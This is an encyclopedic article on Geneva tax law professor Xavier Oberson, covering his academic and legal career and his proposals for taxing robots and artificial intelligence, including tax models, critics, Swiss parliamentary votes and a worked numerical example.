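# Xavier Oberson: the Geneva tax law professor who proposed taxing robots and artificial intelligence

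## Legal training, professorship and tax practice up to 2015

Xavier Oberson is a tax lawyer in Geneva and a professor at the city's university, where he teaches Swiss and international tax law. Outside his field, he is best known for proposing a tax on robots, which he later extended to artificial intelligence. He began this research in 2016, according to the University of Geneva's *Xavier Oberson* page. By then he had spent about twenty-five years on more conventional tax questions, such as how to tax companies and partnerships fairly and how much one state should tell another about its taxpayers' bank accounts.

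AI interests tax lawyers because it could reduce the money states collect from wages. Wages are subject to income tax and to social security contributions, which fund pensions and unemployment insurance. If a machine takes over a job, the state loses both payments, and more people may need unemployment benefits. Oberson described the problem this way in a 2017 interview with the University of Geneva's journal. Whether AI will destroy jobs on a large scale is a question for economists. The legal questions are what the state could tax instead, who would pay, and whether a constitution would allow it. Oberson had worked on versions of all three before anyone asked him about taxing robots.

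### Education, chair and law practice

Oberson earned a law degree at Geneva in 1984, passed the Geneva bar exam in 1987 and received a postgraduate diploma in 1988, according to Legal 500's *Xavier Oberson*, a directory profile supplied by his own firm. After a doctorate at Geneva, he went to Harvard Law School, where in 1992 he completed an LL.M., a master's degree in law, and the school's International Tax Program. His 1993 study compared the tax treatment of interest-rate and currency swaps in the United States, in Switzerland and under the model tax treaty of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that drafts much of the world's tax guidance. Swaps are contracts in which two parties exchange streams of payments.

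Sources differ by a year on the dates of Oberson's doctorate and professorship. The university's journal puts the doctorate in 1990 and the appointment as full professor in 1994. Legal 500 gives 1991 for the doctorate. The *About* page of Oberson's website and the *Xavier Oberson* profile from CEJE, the university's centre for European law, both give 1995 as the year he began teaching at Geneva. The journal's dates are the better guide to the degree and the appointment. The later dates may reflect the publication of his thesis and the start of his teaching.

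Oberson has practised law throughout his academic career. According to Weblaw's *Prof. Xavier Oberson*, he became a partner at Oberson Avocats in 1992, and partner and president of the board at Oberson Abels in February 2016. The firm specialises in tax and has offices in Geneva, Lausanne, Neuchâtel and Sion. He also founded an LL.M. in tax law at the university, which started in 2011 and which he still directs; its eighth intake began in January 2025. In 2012 the Society of Trust and Estate Practitioners, a professional body for advisers to wealthy families, gave him an award for his contribution to the profession.

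### Taxes that steer behaviour

His thesis, published in 1991 as *Les taxes d'orientation: nature juridique et constitutionnalité*, dealt with incentive taxes and their place in the Swiss constitution. These taxes are meant mainly to change behaviour, though they may also raise money. Oberson (1997), in *Fiscalité et liberté économique*, gave everyday examples: levies on solvents and heating oil, rubbish charges intended to reduce waste, and parking meters that keep traffic moving. A state can also reward behaviour, for instance with a tax deduction for energy-saving investment. Other taxes may change behaviour unintentionally. Oberson recalled that gold trading vanished from the Swiss market within days when Switzerland temporarily applied its turnover tax to it.

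The essay grew out of an exam Oberson sat as a young assistant in the law faculty. Professor Charles-André Junod asked how far economic freedom, a right in the federal constitution, limits taxation. Oberson remembered his answer as rather thin, and years later he wrote a fuller one for a volume in Junod's honour. The Federal Supreme Court applied the right only to special taxes on particular business activities, not to general taxes such as the income tax. Oberson thought this distinction unworkable, and his best argument was based on value-added tax, a tax on consumption that businesses collect. Each business charges VAT on its sales, subtracts the VAT it has paid to suppliers and pays the difference to the state. VAT looks like a special tax because it falls only on those who run a business, but it also looks like a general one because it was the federal government's largest source of revenue.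 Oberson proposed judging every tax by its purpose and effects instead of its label.

Several limits would follow. First, a canton (one of the states that make up Switzerland) could not use taxes to direct the economy, though it could pursue social or environmental aims. The court had long ago ruled against a turnover tax on department stores meant to shield small shopkeepers from competition. Second, a tax could not make a trade impossible to carry on. To decide that, Oberson wanted courts to add up all the charges a business bears and to look at the whole trade, since a weak firm's losses prove little. Third, direct competitors should carry the same burden. Oberson acknowledged that the first two limits went further than the court had. Still, the department-store case suggests how a Swiss court might view a cantonal tax that protected one way of working against a newer one.

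Environmental taxes gave him a practical field for these ideas. He wrote on cantonal tax law as a tool of environmental protection in 1993, and with the economist Gonzague Pillet he prepared a report on ecological tax reform for the canton of Geneva in 2000. Pillet, Oberson and colleagues (2001), in *Réforme fiscale écologique*, explained the case for taxes over limits. Under a legal limit, pollution is free up to the permitted level, so polluters have no reason to reduce it further, whereas a tax makes them pay for each unit unless they change what they do. It is a tax reform because the state uses the proceeds to lower other charges, such as those on labour. However the tax is drafted, it raises less money the better it works, so a state that has come to rely on the revenue has a financial interest in continued pollution.

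Switzerland introduced its first incentive taxes of this type, on solvents and extra-light heating oil, at the end of the 1990s. The classification problem from the thesis was still under discussion in 2022, when Bornick and Obrist asked in *La taxation des émissions de CO2* whether Swiss carbon levies are a special kind of tax or a charge tied to something the payer causes or receives.

### Who or what can be a taxpayer

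Oberson also sat as a judge on the federal appeals commission for taxation from its creation in 1994. The commission heard disputes over VAT, withholding tax and stamp duty, according to CDBF's *Xavier Oberson*, a profile by Geneva's banking law centre. VAT was then new in Switzerland, and Oberson (1995) examined its extension to lawyers and notaries, who had never paid a general turnover tax. In its VAT cases the commission checked the rules against economic freedom. He cited it in support of his argument in a 1997 essay, so he was to some extent citing his own colleagues. His website gives 2009 as the end of his term, which is puzzling because the Federal Administrative Court replaced 36 federal appeals commissions in early 2007.

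His largest public task came in January 2000, when the finance minister, Kaspar Villiger, set up an expert commission with Oberson as president. Its eleven members, drawn from universities, tax offices, the cantons and business, had to work out how Switzerland could tax all businesses alike whatever their legal form. A partnership is not a separate taxpayer for income tax, so the partners pay tax on its profit directly. A company, by contrast, is a legal person, which means the law treats it as having rights and duties of its own. It pays tax on its profit, and its shareholders pay again when they receive a dividend.

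The *Rapport de la Commission d'experts pour une imposition neutre des entreprises* (2001) compared the same model business as a company and as a partnership in Bern, Zurich and Geneva. Regardless of what it made or sold, the business did better as a company if it paid out no more than two thirds of its profit, and as a partnership if it regularly paid out all of it.

Behind the arithmetic lay a dispute about ability to pay, the principle that the state should tax people and companies according to their economic means (*capacité contributive* in French). Switzerland treats it as a constitutional rule. For a human being the idea is simple enough. For a company it is not, and the commission set out both positions:

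- A company has an ability to pay of its own, separate from its shareholders'. It can live for ever, its owners risk only what they put in, they can sell their shares easily, and it can grow by keeping its profits.
- Only human beings have means in the sense the constitution intends. Workers and shareholders bear a company's tax in the end, and registering a business as a legal person adds nothing to anybody's wealth.

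The commission declined to choose. Swiss law already taxed companies as separate taxpayers, so a legislature can evidently do this without first settling the philosophical question. Oberson pointed out in the 2017 interview that the law developed legal personality for companies in the nineteenth century, during the industrial revolution, and that this status encouraged people to take business risks. He would return to that precedent when he asked whether a machine could be a taxpayer.

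The commission recommended a flat-rate tax on the business itself, whoever ran it, though small partnerships and sole traders could opt out. Owners would then pay income tax on only 60% of what they received from the business. Because contributions to the state pension scheme depend on earned income, the commission feared that they would fall. It mentioned a wider definition of earned income or even a minimum salary as possible remedies, but acknowledged in its report that it had not had time to study the issue as thoroughly as it wished. Oberson's later worry about automation also concerned the link between business taxes and social security.

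From 2010 he served on the federal commission for the harmonisation of direct taxes. When the government proposed to abolish the special tax regimes that cantons offered to certain companies, Oberson (2014) judged the draft good on the whole but criticised, among other things, its complicated rules on notional interest. Notional interest is a deduction for interest that a company has not paid, calculated on its own capital.

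### Income without money

Swiss law also uses imputed income, which is income the law treats a taxpayer as having even though they received no money. The best-known Swiss case is the rental value of one's own home (*valeur locative* in French, *Eigenmietwert* in German). Homeowners declare as income the rent they would have paid as tenants of their own house, and they may deduct mortgage interest and maintenance. According to Le News' *Swiss vote on imputed rent divides along two lines* (2025), Basel-City first used the idea in 1880. The usual justification is ability to pay, since a household that owns its home outright is better off than one with the same salary that pays rent.

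Many owners never accepted this, and the tax is now being abolished. The vote of 28 September 2025 was formally on a constitutional amendment that lets cantons levy a special property tax on second homes. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Decree on Cantonal Property Taxes on Second Homes* explains that Parliament had tied the abolition of the rental value tax to that amendment, so approving the amendment also abolished the tax. It passed with 57.7% of the vote, although every French-speaking canton, including Geneva, rejected it. The government later decided that the change would take effect in the 2029 tax year, rejecting the Alpine cantons' request to wait until at least 2030, according to Swissinfo's *From 2029, imputed rental value will no longer be taxable*. Until then, owners must still declare the notional rent. From 1 January 2029, they can deduct maintenance and mortgage interest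 only for rented property, except that first-time buyers get a temporary allowance for mortgage interest, as Le News' *Federal Council will scrap imputed rental value from 2029* (2026) reports.

The ballot also gives some idea of how much weight ability to pay carries in Switzerland. According to Mondaq's *Abolition of the taxation on imputed rental value tax*, a tax on second homes alone conflicts with that principle and with equal treatment, so the amendment had to expressly permit cantons to depart from both. Voters did not forbid taxes on imputed income in general, but anyone who proposes a new tax on money nobody has received must now take into account that the Swiss have just voted to abolish their most familiar one.

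### Textbooks and the end of bank secrecy

Most Swiss readers of tax law would have first known Oberson through his textbooks. *Droit fiscal suisse* (1998) covers all of Swiss tax law in 499 pages, and its third edition (2006) added tax litigation and criminal tax law. Its companion, *Précis de droit fiscal international* (2001), covers international tax law, the rules that decide which state may tax cross-border income. It reached a fourth edition in 2014. The university's repository, Archive ouverte UNIGE, also lists work on trusts, art collectors, visiting athletes and charitable giving, as well as a treatise on VAT and a 2005 feasibility study on reforming health insurance subsidies through a negative income tax or a tax credit.

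From 2009 Oberson spent much of his time on the sharing of tax information between countries. Switzerland had long withheld bank records from foreign tax authorities except in cases such as fraud, but pressure to share them grew after the 2008 financial crisis. On 5 March 2009, according to its press release *Procédures de recours concernant l'entraide administrative* (2009), the Federal Administrative Court decided the first two appeals against handing over the bank documents of an American citizen and his company in the British Virgin Islands. Eight days later the government announced that it would adopt the OECD standard on sharing tax information.

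That decision meant reopening double taxation treaties, in which two states divide the right to tax and agree what information their authorities must share. By his own account, Oberson joined the expert group on international tax cooperation that the government set up that month, and was part of the Swiss team that negotiated a new treaty with the United States. His articles followed events closely, and their titles became more dramatic. One title from 2013 describes Switzerland's path from the crossbow to the "big bang".

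*International Exchange of Information in Tax Matters* (2015) brought this work together. It explains how states moved towards automatic exchange, in which banks report foreign customers' accounts and tax authorities pass the data on without a request, and examines the treaties and model agreements one by one. The Swiss parliament adopted the laws for automatic exchange in that year's winter session, according to the business federation economiesuisse. Bank secrecy towards foreign tax authorities was largely over, but within Switzerland it still protected customers from their own tax office. Oberson revised the book in 2018 and 2023. In November 2025 the Swiss government approved rules extending the exchange from 1 January 2026.

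## The first arguments for a robot tax, 2016 to 2018

Oberson turned to robot taxation soon after the Swiss parliament passed the laws on automatic exchange of bank data. In *Taxing artificial intelligence*, a later commentary for CDBF, the Geneva banking law centre, he wrote that he had argued for taxing robots since the beginning of 2016. His earliest known article on the subject dates from 2017, so the evidence for the earlier date is his own statement and the university profile, which also gives 2016 as the start of his research.

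Oberson introduced the idea of an "electronic ability to pay" in *Taxer les robots ?* (Oberson, 2017), published in the second 2017 issue of *Aktuelle Juristische Praxis*, a Swiss law journal. On 21 February 2017 he gave the opening lecture of the University of Geneva's spring semester, a free public event. According to the flyer, *Taxer les robots?* (University of Geneva, 2017), his thesis was that making robots legal persons could open the way to taxing them. In April he presented the argument to an international readership in *Taxing Robots?* (Oberson, 2017), published in the *World Tax Journal*, and a Chinese translation came out the same year. He followed it with a short piece for the OECD's yearbook on 26 May. In January 2018 he covered the subject in two pages for practitioners in *Towards taxation of robots or their use ?* (Oberson, 2018).

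### The argument

In his interview with the University of Geneva's journal, Oberson accepted the usual view among economists that new technology moves jobs rather than destroying them, because it also creates new needs. But he thought AI might be different, because its developers want machines that reason and learn, and such machines would enter occupations that had seemed safe from automation. The journal gave the example of Ross, a program that an American law firm had adopted to search bankruptcy case law.

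In his 2017 OECD yearbook article, *How taxing robots could help bridge future revenue gaps*, Oberson acknowledged that economists disagreed about the effect of automation on employment, and he made the rest of his argument conditional on large job losses. According to Swissinfo's *Should robots be taxed for stealing jobs?*, the consultancy Deloitte estimated that automation could in principle take over half of all Swiss jobs. Yet automation had created more jobs than it had destroyed over the previous 25 years, and Deloitte expected another 270,000 by 2025. Oberson agreed that there would be new jobs, but thought the losses would probably be larger.

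Oberson next argued that replacing workers has a double effect on public budgets, which receive less money from wages while more people need support. In *Taxing robots*, a later TEDxGeneva talk, he added a third effect, a fall in consumption. However, a business that replaces an employee saves the wage, and whatever part of the saving becomes profit is taxable. The state therefore loses income tax revenue overall only if it taxes profit more lightly than wages. Bogenschneider (2020) argued in *Will Robots Agree to Pay Taxes?* that it does, because legislators designed tax systems to exempt capital such as robots, or at least to tax it less than labour. Oberson's case is stronger on social security, because Swiss pension contributions depend on earned income and higher profits do not replace them.

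Oberson suggested that robots could follow the same legal path as companies. Once the law had made companies persons, legislators treated them as having their own ability to pay and taxed their profits. If the law gave a robot legal personality, it might also recognise an electronic ability to pay, meaning a taxable capacity that belonged to the robot itself. In the *World Tax Journal*, Oberson attributed the ability to pay to the employer or owner at first, and to the robot only once the technology allowed it. During the first stage, the business would pay the tax, for example on an imputed salary, which is the wage that humans would have earned for the same work.

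The precedent shows that a legislature can create a new kind of taxpayer, but not that a robot would have anything to pay with. A company has capital from its shareholders and keeps profits in its own name, whereas a robot in 2017 owned nothing and its earnings went to its owner. The expert commission that Oberson chaired in 2000 and 2001 had already recorded the view that registering a business adds nothing to anybody's wealth, an objection that applies more strongly to a machine.

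In July 2020, a student raised a related doubt with Oberson for a bachelor's thesis, *Faut-il taxer les robots dans le canton de Genève ?* (Boudemia, 2020). Companies usually have several owners, but a robot would normally have one, who could use it as a tax shield. Oberson replied that commercial law already covers similar structures, such as holding companies, which own other companies. He said robot ownership would need rules, but he did not expect a serious problem. His answer addresses who controls the robot but not where its money would come from. He later included separate assets among his conditions for making an AI system a taxpayer.

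### Autonomy as the test

A tax on robots requires a legal definition that distinguishes a robot from other machines, such as a coffee machine. Oberson proposed autonomy as the criterion. The tax would cover a robot that makes decisions and corrects itself, but not an assembly-line machine that someone switches on in the morning and off at night.

In the same interview he rejected a test based on humanoid appearance, an idea that the journal attributed to the European Parliament. He argued that a business could escape the tax by putting the same intelligence into a box that did not look human. It is doubtful how seriously the Parliament took the idea. Its rapporteur, the Luxembourg Social Democrat Mady Delvaux, defined a robot in an interview with the European Parliament (2017) as a physical machine with sensors, connected to its surroundings to exchange and analyse data. By May, Oberson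 himself was describing the Parliament's definition as based on autonomy, self-learning and adaptation.

Delvaux's version still required a physical machine, but Oberson's yearbook piece called for a "form neutral" definition that would cover software bots as well as robots and consider their effect on human work. This is close to his 1997 view that a tax's label should not decide how courts treat it. This definition also meant he could later move from robots to AI without changing the test.

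Dario Floreano, who directed a robotics laboratory at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, disputed the distinction. He told Swissinfo that robotic arms had been replacing people on factory floors for fifty years, making better and cheaper goods, and that he saw no reason to tax more advanced robots differently. Oberson agreed that treating robots differently from other machines required objective reasons. He cited their ability to evolve, decide and learn from experience, which would let them take over work that earlier machines could not do. Floreano still has a point. A simple machine that replaces ten workers costs the pension scheme as much as an autonomous one that does the same, but the autonomy test would tax only the second. The test is better for predicting which machines will cause mass unemployment than for measuring how much revenue each one costs the state.

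### Who was first

The university's journal described Oberson in February 2017 as one of the first to study the taxation of robots. In the 2020 interview with Boudemia, he called himself one of the forerunners and recalled that people had found the concept hard to imagine.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2016 | An EU draft proposes treating robots as "electronic persons"; by his own account, Oberson starts arguing for a robot tax |
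| 12 January 2017 | The European Parliament's legal affairs committee adopts its report on robotics |
| Late January 2017 | Benoît Hamon wins the French Socialist primary with a robot tax in his programme |
| 3 February 2017 | Oberson appears in a Swiss television news item on taxing robots |
| 16 February 2017 | The European Parliament adopts the report but rejects a robot tax |
| 17 February 2017 | *Quartz* publishes an interview in which Bill Gates supports a robot tax |
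| 21 February 2017 | Oberson gives the Geneva lecture |
| 17 March 2017 | Ryan Abbott and Bret Bogenschneider release *Should Robots Pay Taxes?* |
| April 2017 | Oberson's article appears in the *World Tax Journal* |

Oberson clearly made his proposal in public before Gates and before the paper by Abbott and Bogenschneider, since Avis d'expert·e·s' *Labour market, towards a tax on robots* (2017) dates the television item to 3 February. Without a text of his from early 2016, nobody can say whether he also preceded the European Union. Its 2016 draft combined electronic personhood with a levy on the owner, as Oberson's plan did. According to Vice's *A French Presidential Candidate Wants to Tax Robots to Save Human Workers*, the draft would have made owners liable for social security payments for their robots. It is still fair to call Oberson "one of the first", and few others in Switzerland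 were making the case. Avis d'expert·e·s' *Taxing robots?* (2017) records that, the day before his lecture, another television programme introduced him by remarking that Switzerland, unlike France with Hamon, had not yet taken up the debate.

The people in the table differed on the tax's purpose and design. Hamon wanted it to fund a universal basic income. Gates wanted to slow automation, but Oberson said he did not share that aim and told the university's journal that he was entirely in favour of using robots. Abbott and Bogenschneider were more concerned that the tax system favoured machines over workers. In his yearbook piece, Oberson cited their paper and described an alternative to his own models, an automation tax that rises as a company's workforce shrinks relative to its sales.

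The European Parliament rejected a robot tax but supported electronic personhood, the legal foundation of Oberson's proposal, so that robots could compensate for damage they caused. Supporting this status for liability did not commit the Parliament to accepting it for taxation. Oberson thought the status quite feasible and expected liability to develop in the same order as taxation, with the business that owns the robot responsible first and perhaps the robot itself later.

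### Objections from business and the tax administration

The Swiss business federation economiesuisse immediately opposed the idea. Thomas Pletscher, its head of competition and regulation, told Swissinfo that corporate income tax already covers the value robots create, as it does for every other means of production, and that a separate tax on robots would distort business decisions and harm innovation. The federation repeated the point about corporate income tax in *L'imposition des entreprises à l'ère numérique* (November 2017).

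Oberson replied that a business with robots also saves social security contributions, perhaps for several workers, and that this saving would offset the tax. If the tax took back only that saving, the robot would cost no more than the employee in this respect, so his reply is a reasonable answer to the objection about distortion. The objection about double taxation is harder to answer, and Oberson himself had named it as a likely criticism. To avoid double taxation, he suggested charging businesses only social contributions on a theoretical income, or applying VAT to services that robots provide.

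economiesuisse's undated opinion piece *Plaidoyer contre une politique fiscale «visionnaire»* compared the robot tax with a tax on emails that had attracted interest in the United States, the European Commission and the UN some twenty years earlier. Supporters of the email tax had also hoped to slow a technology down, compensate those who lost out and secure social insurance. The federation argued that nobody would propose taxing emails now, and that in another twenty years people might be equally glad that the robot tax had never arrived. The comparison is effective against a tax meant to slow technology down, but it has less bearing on Oberson's main concern, because email never threatened to remove the wages that pay for pensions.

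Swissmem, which represents Swiss manufacturers, was worried about competitiveness. Its spokesman, Ivo Zimmermann, said the tax would hurt Swiss industry just as digital technology was opening up new business models. Oberson largely agreed with his critics on this point. He said that one country could not introduce the tax alone, and that robots are easy enough to move that tax havens for them could appear quickly. But he concluded that governments should start the discussion before they needed the money, because international agreement would take years, as the unfinished attempt to tax financial transactions showed. When Boudemia asked in 2020 whether such a tax was realistic, he replied that by the same reasoning no state would ever have introduced a tax on companies.

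Simon Schnyder, an economist at the federal tax administration, made the most thorough Swiss criticism in La Vie économique (2018), citing Oberson, Gates, and Abbott and Bogenschneider. He treated a robot tax as a tax on productive capital, which makes investment more expensive and so slows growth. He argued that under any definition of a robot, two firms making the same product would pay different amounts of tax because they used different technology, which would give them a reason to choose the less taxed technology over the more efficient one. He also thought the owners would not bear the whole cost. Wages tend to follow productivity, so workers would pay part of it through slower wage growth, and consumers would pay part through prices that fell less than they could have. He also cited a recent American study, which found that using robot taxes to reduce inequality brought a small benefit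 and a large loss of efficiency.

Schnyder set aside the dispute about how many jobs would disappear, though he thought most would change rather than vanish. If he is right, his case against the tax is strong, because there is little revenue to replace. If the losses are large, the state has to find the money somewhere, and a robot tax should be compared with the other taxes it would otherwise have to raise.

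### Parliament and the Geneva checkouts

The proposal reached federal politics within a week of the lecture, when Mathias Reynard, a Socialist member of parliament from Valais, submitted a postulate, a request that the government study a question and report on it. He called a robot tax a suitable response to the expected job losses. In an earlier postulate, which passed without discussion in 2015, Reynard had asked how automation would affect jobs and the social insurance system, according to Zumbach's *Risiken und Chancen der Automatisierungsprozesse*.

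The government explained its opposition in answer to a companion request by Lisa Mazzone, a Green from Geneva. Heidelberger (2024) summarises the reply in *Roboter besteuern. Vorsicht ist besser als Nachsicht*. The government conceded that AI could change the structure of the economy and interfere with the working of the tax system. But it rejected Oberson's first premise, citing a January 2017 report that forecast hardly any harm to total employment and therefore none to social insurance. It also regarded a robot tax as a new tax on capital that would hold back innovation and productivity.

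On 28 February 2018 the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament, rejected Reynard's postulate by 133 votes to 54, with 7 abstentions. The roll call in the Swiss Parliament's *Prüfung der Zweckmässigkeit einer Besteuerung von Robotern* (2018) shows that Socialists and Greens cast 51 of the 54 votes in favour. Six of the seven members who abstained represented Geneva, Vaud or Fribourg, perhaps partly because the subject had received attention in French-speaking Switzerland. Mazzone's request also failed, by 134 votes to 51, so parliament did not commission a study.

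On 22 February 2017, the day after the lecture, eighteen members of Geneva's cantonal parliament filed a more concrete proposal, a bill to tax self-service checkouts. The timing suggests that they had drafted it without waiting for Oberson. The bill, *Projet de loi pour le maintien de l'emploi, de la qualité* (Deneys, Calame and colleagues, 2017), set the charge at 10,000 francs a month for each machine. Shops that kept staffed tills would get a small reduction. For example, a shop whose staffed tills accounted for half of all till hours would save 500 francs per machine. Vocational training would receive 30% of the proceeds, and the other 70% would go to shops without automatic checkouts, according to how many people they employed.

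This was an incentive tax of the kind Oberson had studied in his thesis. Its sponsors wrote that automatic checkouts brought society no added value, and they wanted shops to keep their cashiers. The tax seems open to objection by the standards of his 1997 essay, because it would have steered the retail trade and given most of the money taken from some shops to their direct competitors. The sponsors could have answered that protecting jobs is a social aim, which he allowed. In the longer term they favoured social charges on automatic machines and robots generally, which is closer to his own proposal.

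The bill seems never to have become law. In 2022, Yannick Maury asked the neighbouring canton of Vaud to study a similar levy. Supporters on the finance committee mentioned earlier discussions in Swiss left-wing parties but no canton that had such a tax. Mischler (2022), in *Rapport de minorité de la Commission des finances*, named Oberson and Gates as evidence that the idea also appealed to people who clearly favoured free markets. Oberson had called for a debate on taxing work that humans no longer do, but a supermarket checkout would probably fail his test of autonomy because it doesn't learn or make decisions.

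## The book "Taxing Robots", its tax models and its critics, 2019 to 2023

Oberson expanded his articles into a book, *Taxing Robots*, which Edward Elgar published in May 2019. In its 187 pages, he first discusses the development of AI, the definition of a robot and the question of legal personality, and then argues for a tax. Three chapters on existing law cover how states already tax the profits from robots, what the dispute over taxing digital companies means for robots, and how VAT applies to robots' work. He then designs new taxes, tests them against international tax law and discusses how to pay for the costs of automation, including a universal basic income.

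The same year he condensed the argument into two pages for a Barcelona Economics Institute report, *The Taxation of Robots* (Durán-Cabré, Daubanes and colleagues, 2019). A footnote there cites an article supporting a robot tax that he published in the newspaper *Le Temps* on 17 October 2016. This is his earliest known article on the subject, four months before the Geneva lecture, but it does not confirm that he began early in 2016. A French edition of the book, *Taxer les robots*, followed in June 2020. That year the tax journal Intertax reviewed the English edition in a *Literature Review* in its third issue, and the British Tax Review published a four-page notice.

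In *Robot Taxes* (Oberson, 2021) he added a different justification, that taxing robots themselves might eventually be necessary to protect the integrity of the tax system. He then co-wrote *Taxation of Big Data* (2023), which dealt with data instead of machines, with Alara Efsun Yazıcıoğlu. She had started in tax law in 2009 as a research and teaching assistant working with him, according to the bookseller Akademibokhandeln. In his later slides *Taxer l'intelligence artificielle* (Oberson, 2026), Oberson listed a tax on data among the alternatives to taxing AI.

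### Ways of taxing the use of robots

As long as a robot has no money of its own, the business that uses it has to pay the tax. The models therefore differ mainly in what they tax.

Oberson puts the imputed salary first. The business would pay income or profit tax and social security contributions on it. He compares this with the Swiss tax on the rental value of one's own home. Finding the right wage is difficult. Chand, Kostić and Reis (2020), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence and Robots*, point out that one robot may combine parts of several jobs, or share a task with people and other robots. The business would then have to work out what each contributed and look for comparable salaries. Multinational companies already do something similar when they set prices between their own subsidiaries, and disputes over those prices are increasing around the world.

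It is also unclear how long the business would have to keep paying. A post on the blog Conscious Entities describes a hypothetical firm that replaces ten workers with ten robots. A year later a hundred more people have gone, and the tax inspector notices that someone has turned up the robots' speed. The firm replies that it reorganised its work and would have needed fewer people anyway, and asks whether it must pay tax for ever on salaries unrelated to its present business. In his 2019 presidential campaign, Bill de Blasio, then mayor of New York, proposed charging five years of payroll taxes for each worker replaced. Oberson wrote in his 2024 commentary for CDBF that taxes to offset the social cost of job losses could be justified in the short term, to ease the transition. That suggests a time limit, but he did not name one.

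A lump sum would avoid the search for comparable wages. The state would charge a fixed amount that roughly reflects the owner's extra ability to pay. But if the amount is the same for every robot, a business that replaces one worker pays as much as one that replaces ten. The tax office would also have to count robots. Conscious Entities gives the example of a factory run from one central computer. If the factory counts as a single robot, its owner would pay much less than a competitor with a processor in every machine. An imputed salary largely avoids this problem because it depends on the work replaced.

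The automation tax does not require a definition of a robot. In Ryan Abbott and Bret Bogenschneider's version, the tax office divides a company's profit or sales by its spending on employees, and charges extra tax on the profit if the ratio exceeds a threshold. The weakness is that many companies have high profits and few employees for reasons unrelated to automation. Chand and colleagues add that a ratio based on sales would hurt retailers, which often have high sales but thin margins.

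South Korea came closest to putting one of these ideas into practice, by reducing an existing tax break rather than creating a new tax. It had allowed businesses to deduct between 3% and 7% of what they invested in productivity-raising equipment, depending on their size, and for 2018 and 2019 it cut that rate by two percentage points. On an investment of 1 million, the change cost a business at most 20,000. Because the measure is based on the purchase price, the state collects revenue only when a business buys a machine, not during the years the machine is in use. The Greek tax scholar Christina Dimitropoulou found that the rules did not clearly define which equipment qualified. The survey *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a study suggesting that the measure may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs, which is a different aim from replacing lost revenue.

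VAT already applies to robots and to what they produce, as Oberson acknowledged in 2019. A special VAT measure would put a higher rate on the value that robots add, or stop businesses from reclaiming the VAT they pay on automated equipment. With a higher rate, a business would have to separate the robot's contribution from the other inputs, which is hardly easier than calculating an imputed salary. Ordinary VAT has the advantage of depending on the product's price, whether people or machines made it, so automation reduces VAT revenue only if people buy less.

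The last model treats the robot as an object, like a car or a boat, and taxes its owner at a flat rate or according to its type. In his 2017 yearbook article for the OECD, Oberson wrote that such a tax did not suit robots that replace workers, but by 2019 he presented it as a more traditional solution and mentioned American taxes on drones and self-driving cars. A San Francisco measure set a tax of up to 3.25% of the fare on driverless rides, or 1.5% on shared ones. An object tax works for things an owner can register, but a customer-service chatbot has no body, and its market value is hard to estimate each year. Taxing only a few kinds of machine also fits poorly with Oberson's condition that the state treat alike all businesses whose robots affect human work. The 2017 Geneva bill on self-service checkouts had the same problem, and it failed, according to Chand and colleagues.

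### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A firm spends CHF 800,000 a year on staff and replaces them with an AI system that costs CHF 600,000 a year. Taxes and social contributions take 25% of wages, and profit tax takes 14%. Nothing else about the business changes.

| Situation | State revenue (CHF) | Firm's gain from automating, after tax (CHF) |
|---|---:|---:|
| People do the work | 200,000 | – |
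| AI, no robot tax | 28,000 | 172,000 |
| AI, 25% tax on the imputed salary, deductible from profit | 200,000 | 0 |
| AI, 25% tax on the imputed salary, not deductible | 228,000 | −28,000 |
| AI, 25% tax only on the CHF 200,000 saved, deductible | 71,000 | 129,000 |

Without a robot tax, the firm saves 200,000 and pays 14% of that in profit tax, so the state's revenue falls from 200,000 to 28,000. A 25% tax on the imputed salary of 800,000 brings in the 200,000 that the state lost. If the firm can deduct this tax, it has no extra profit to tax and neither gains nor loses money by replacing the staff with AI. If it cannot, the robot tax takes the whole saving and the firm still owes 28,000 in profit tax on it, so it would lose money by automating.

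The business federation economiesuisse's objection about double taxation is therefore correct only if the law allows no deduction. With a deduction, the two taxes together take no more than the state used to collect from wages. Oberson's 2026 slides still list economic double taxation among the problems to solve, alongside the possibility of replacing obsolete taxes.

The deductible version would still stop some automation. Without a robot tax, a firm would buy a system that costs 700,000 to replace staff who cost 800,000, but with the tax the system would cost 900,000. A supporter can answer that the workers take home only 600,000, so the machine is cheaper only because the state taxes wages and not machines. This is a good answer if the workers would otherwise be unemployed. Chand and colleagues observe, however, that people who lose their jobs can find others. If these workers would have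 found equally well-paid work, the state would still have collected 200,000 from their wages, so the tax blocks a useful machine without protecting any revenue. Oberson says he does not want to slow innovation, but an imputed salary tax would do so to some extent.

The example ignores the tax paid by the system's supplier. If a Swiss supplier spent the whole 600,000 on wages, the state would collect 150,000 from those wages, and its loss would fall from 172,000 to 22,000. If the supplier is abroad, Switzerland may collect very little.

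### Does automation reduce tax revenue?

Julien Daubanes of the University of Geneva and Pierre-Yves Yanni of HEC Montréal made a broader version of this point in the same Barcelona report as Oberson. They argued that robots increase production by more than their owners receive for them. If workers as a group keep the same share of national income, their total pay rises, with people in routine jobs earning less and those in other jobs earning more. Tax revenue then rises too, provided that the tax system does not take a smaller share of higher incomes. On this view, the state does not need a robot tax to protect its revenue.

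Daubanes and Yanni's argument assumes that workers keep their share of national income. Suppose that national income is 1,000 and workers receive 600 of it. If robots raise income to 1,100, total wages fall if the workers' share drops below about 54.5%. Oberson fears exactly this kind of fall in the workers' share, so the assumption excludes much of the disagreement. Still, their objection shows that he cannot infer lost revenue from lost jobs without saying what happens to everybody else's income.

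The evidence on whether robots reduce tax revenue is mixed. *Automation and taxation*, a study of nineteen EU countries from 1995 to 2016, found that before 2008 the spread of robots was associated with lower total tax revenue. Output and income from labour and capital also fell, contrary to the assumption that robots raise production. After 2007 the negative effects became smaller. Information and communication technology had a weak but lasting effect on total revenue throughout the period. These findings support some concern about revenue, but they cover industrial robots and older software, and the data end before today's AI systems appeared. Oberson seems not to have published a reply to Daubanes and Yanni. In his article in the report, he said that nobody could know whether the optimists or the pessimists were right.

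### When economists would tax robots

Daubanes and Yanni were less hostile to a robot tax as a means of reducing inequality. They start from a 1971 result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, which implies that a state should let firms produce as efficiently as possible and redistribute through income tax, rather than tax goods that businesses use to make other goods, such as robots. But the result assumes that the state can tax different kinds of worker at different rates. In practice everybody faces the same income tax schedule, and if it becomes too steep, highly skilled people may choose to work less. Hisahiro Naito showed in 1999 that under these conditions a tax on such goods can be worthwhile, because it narrows the gap in pre-tax wages.

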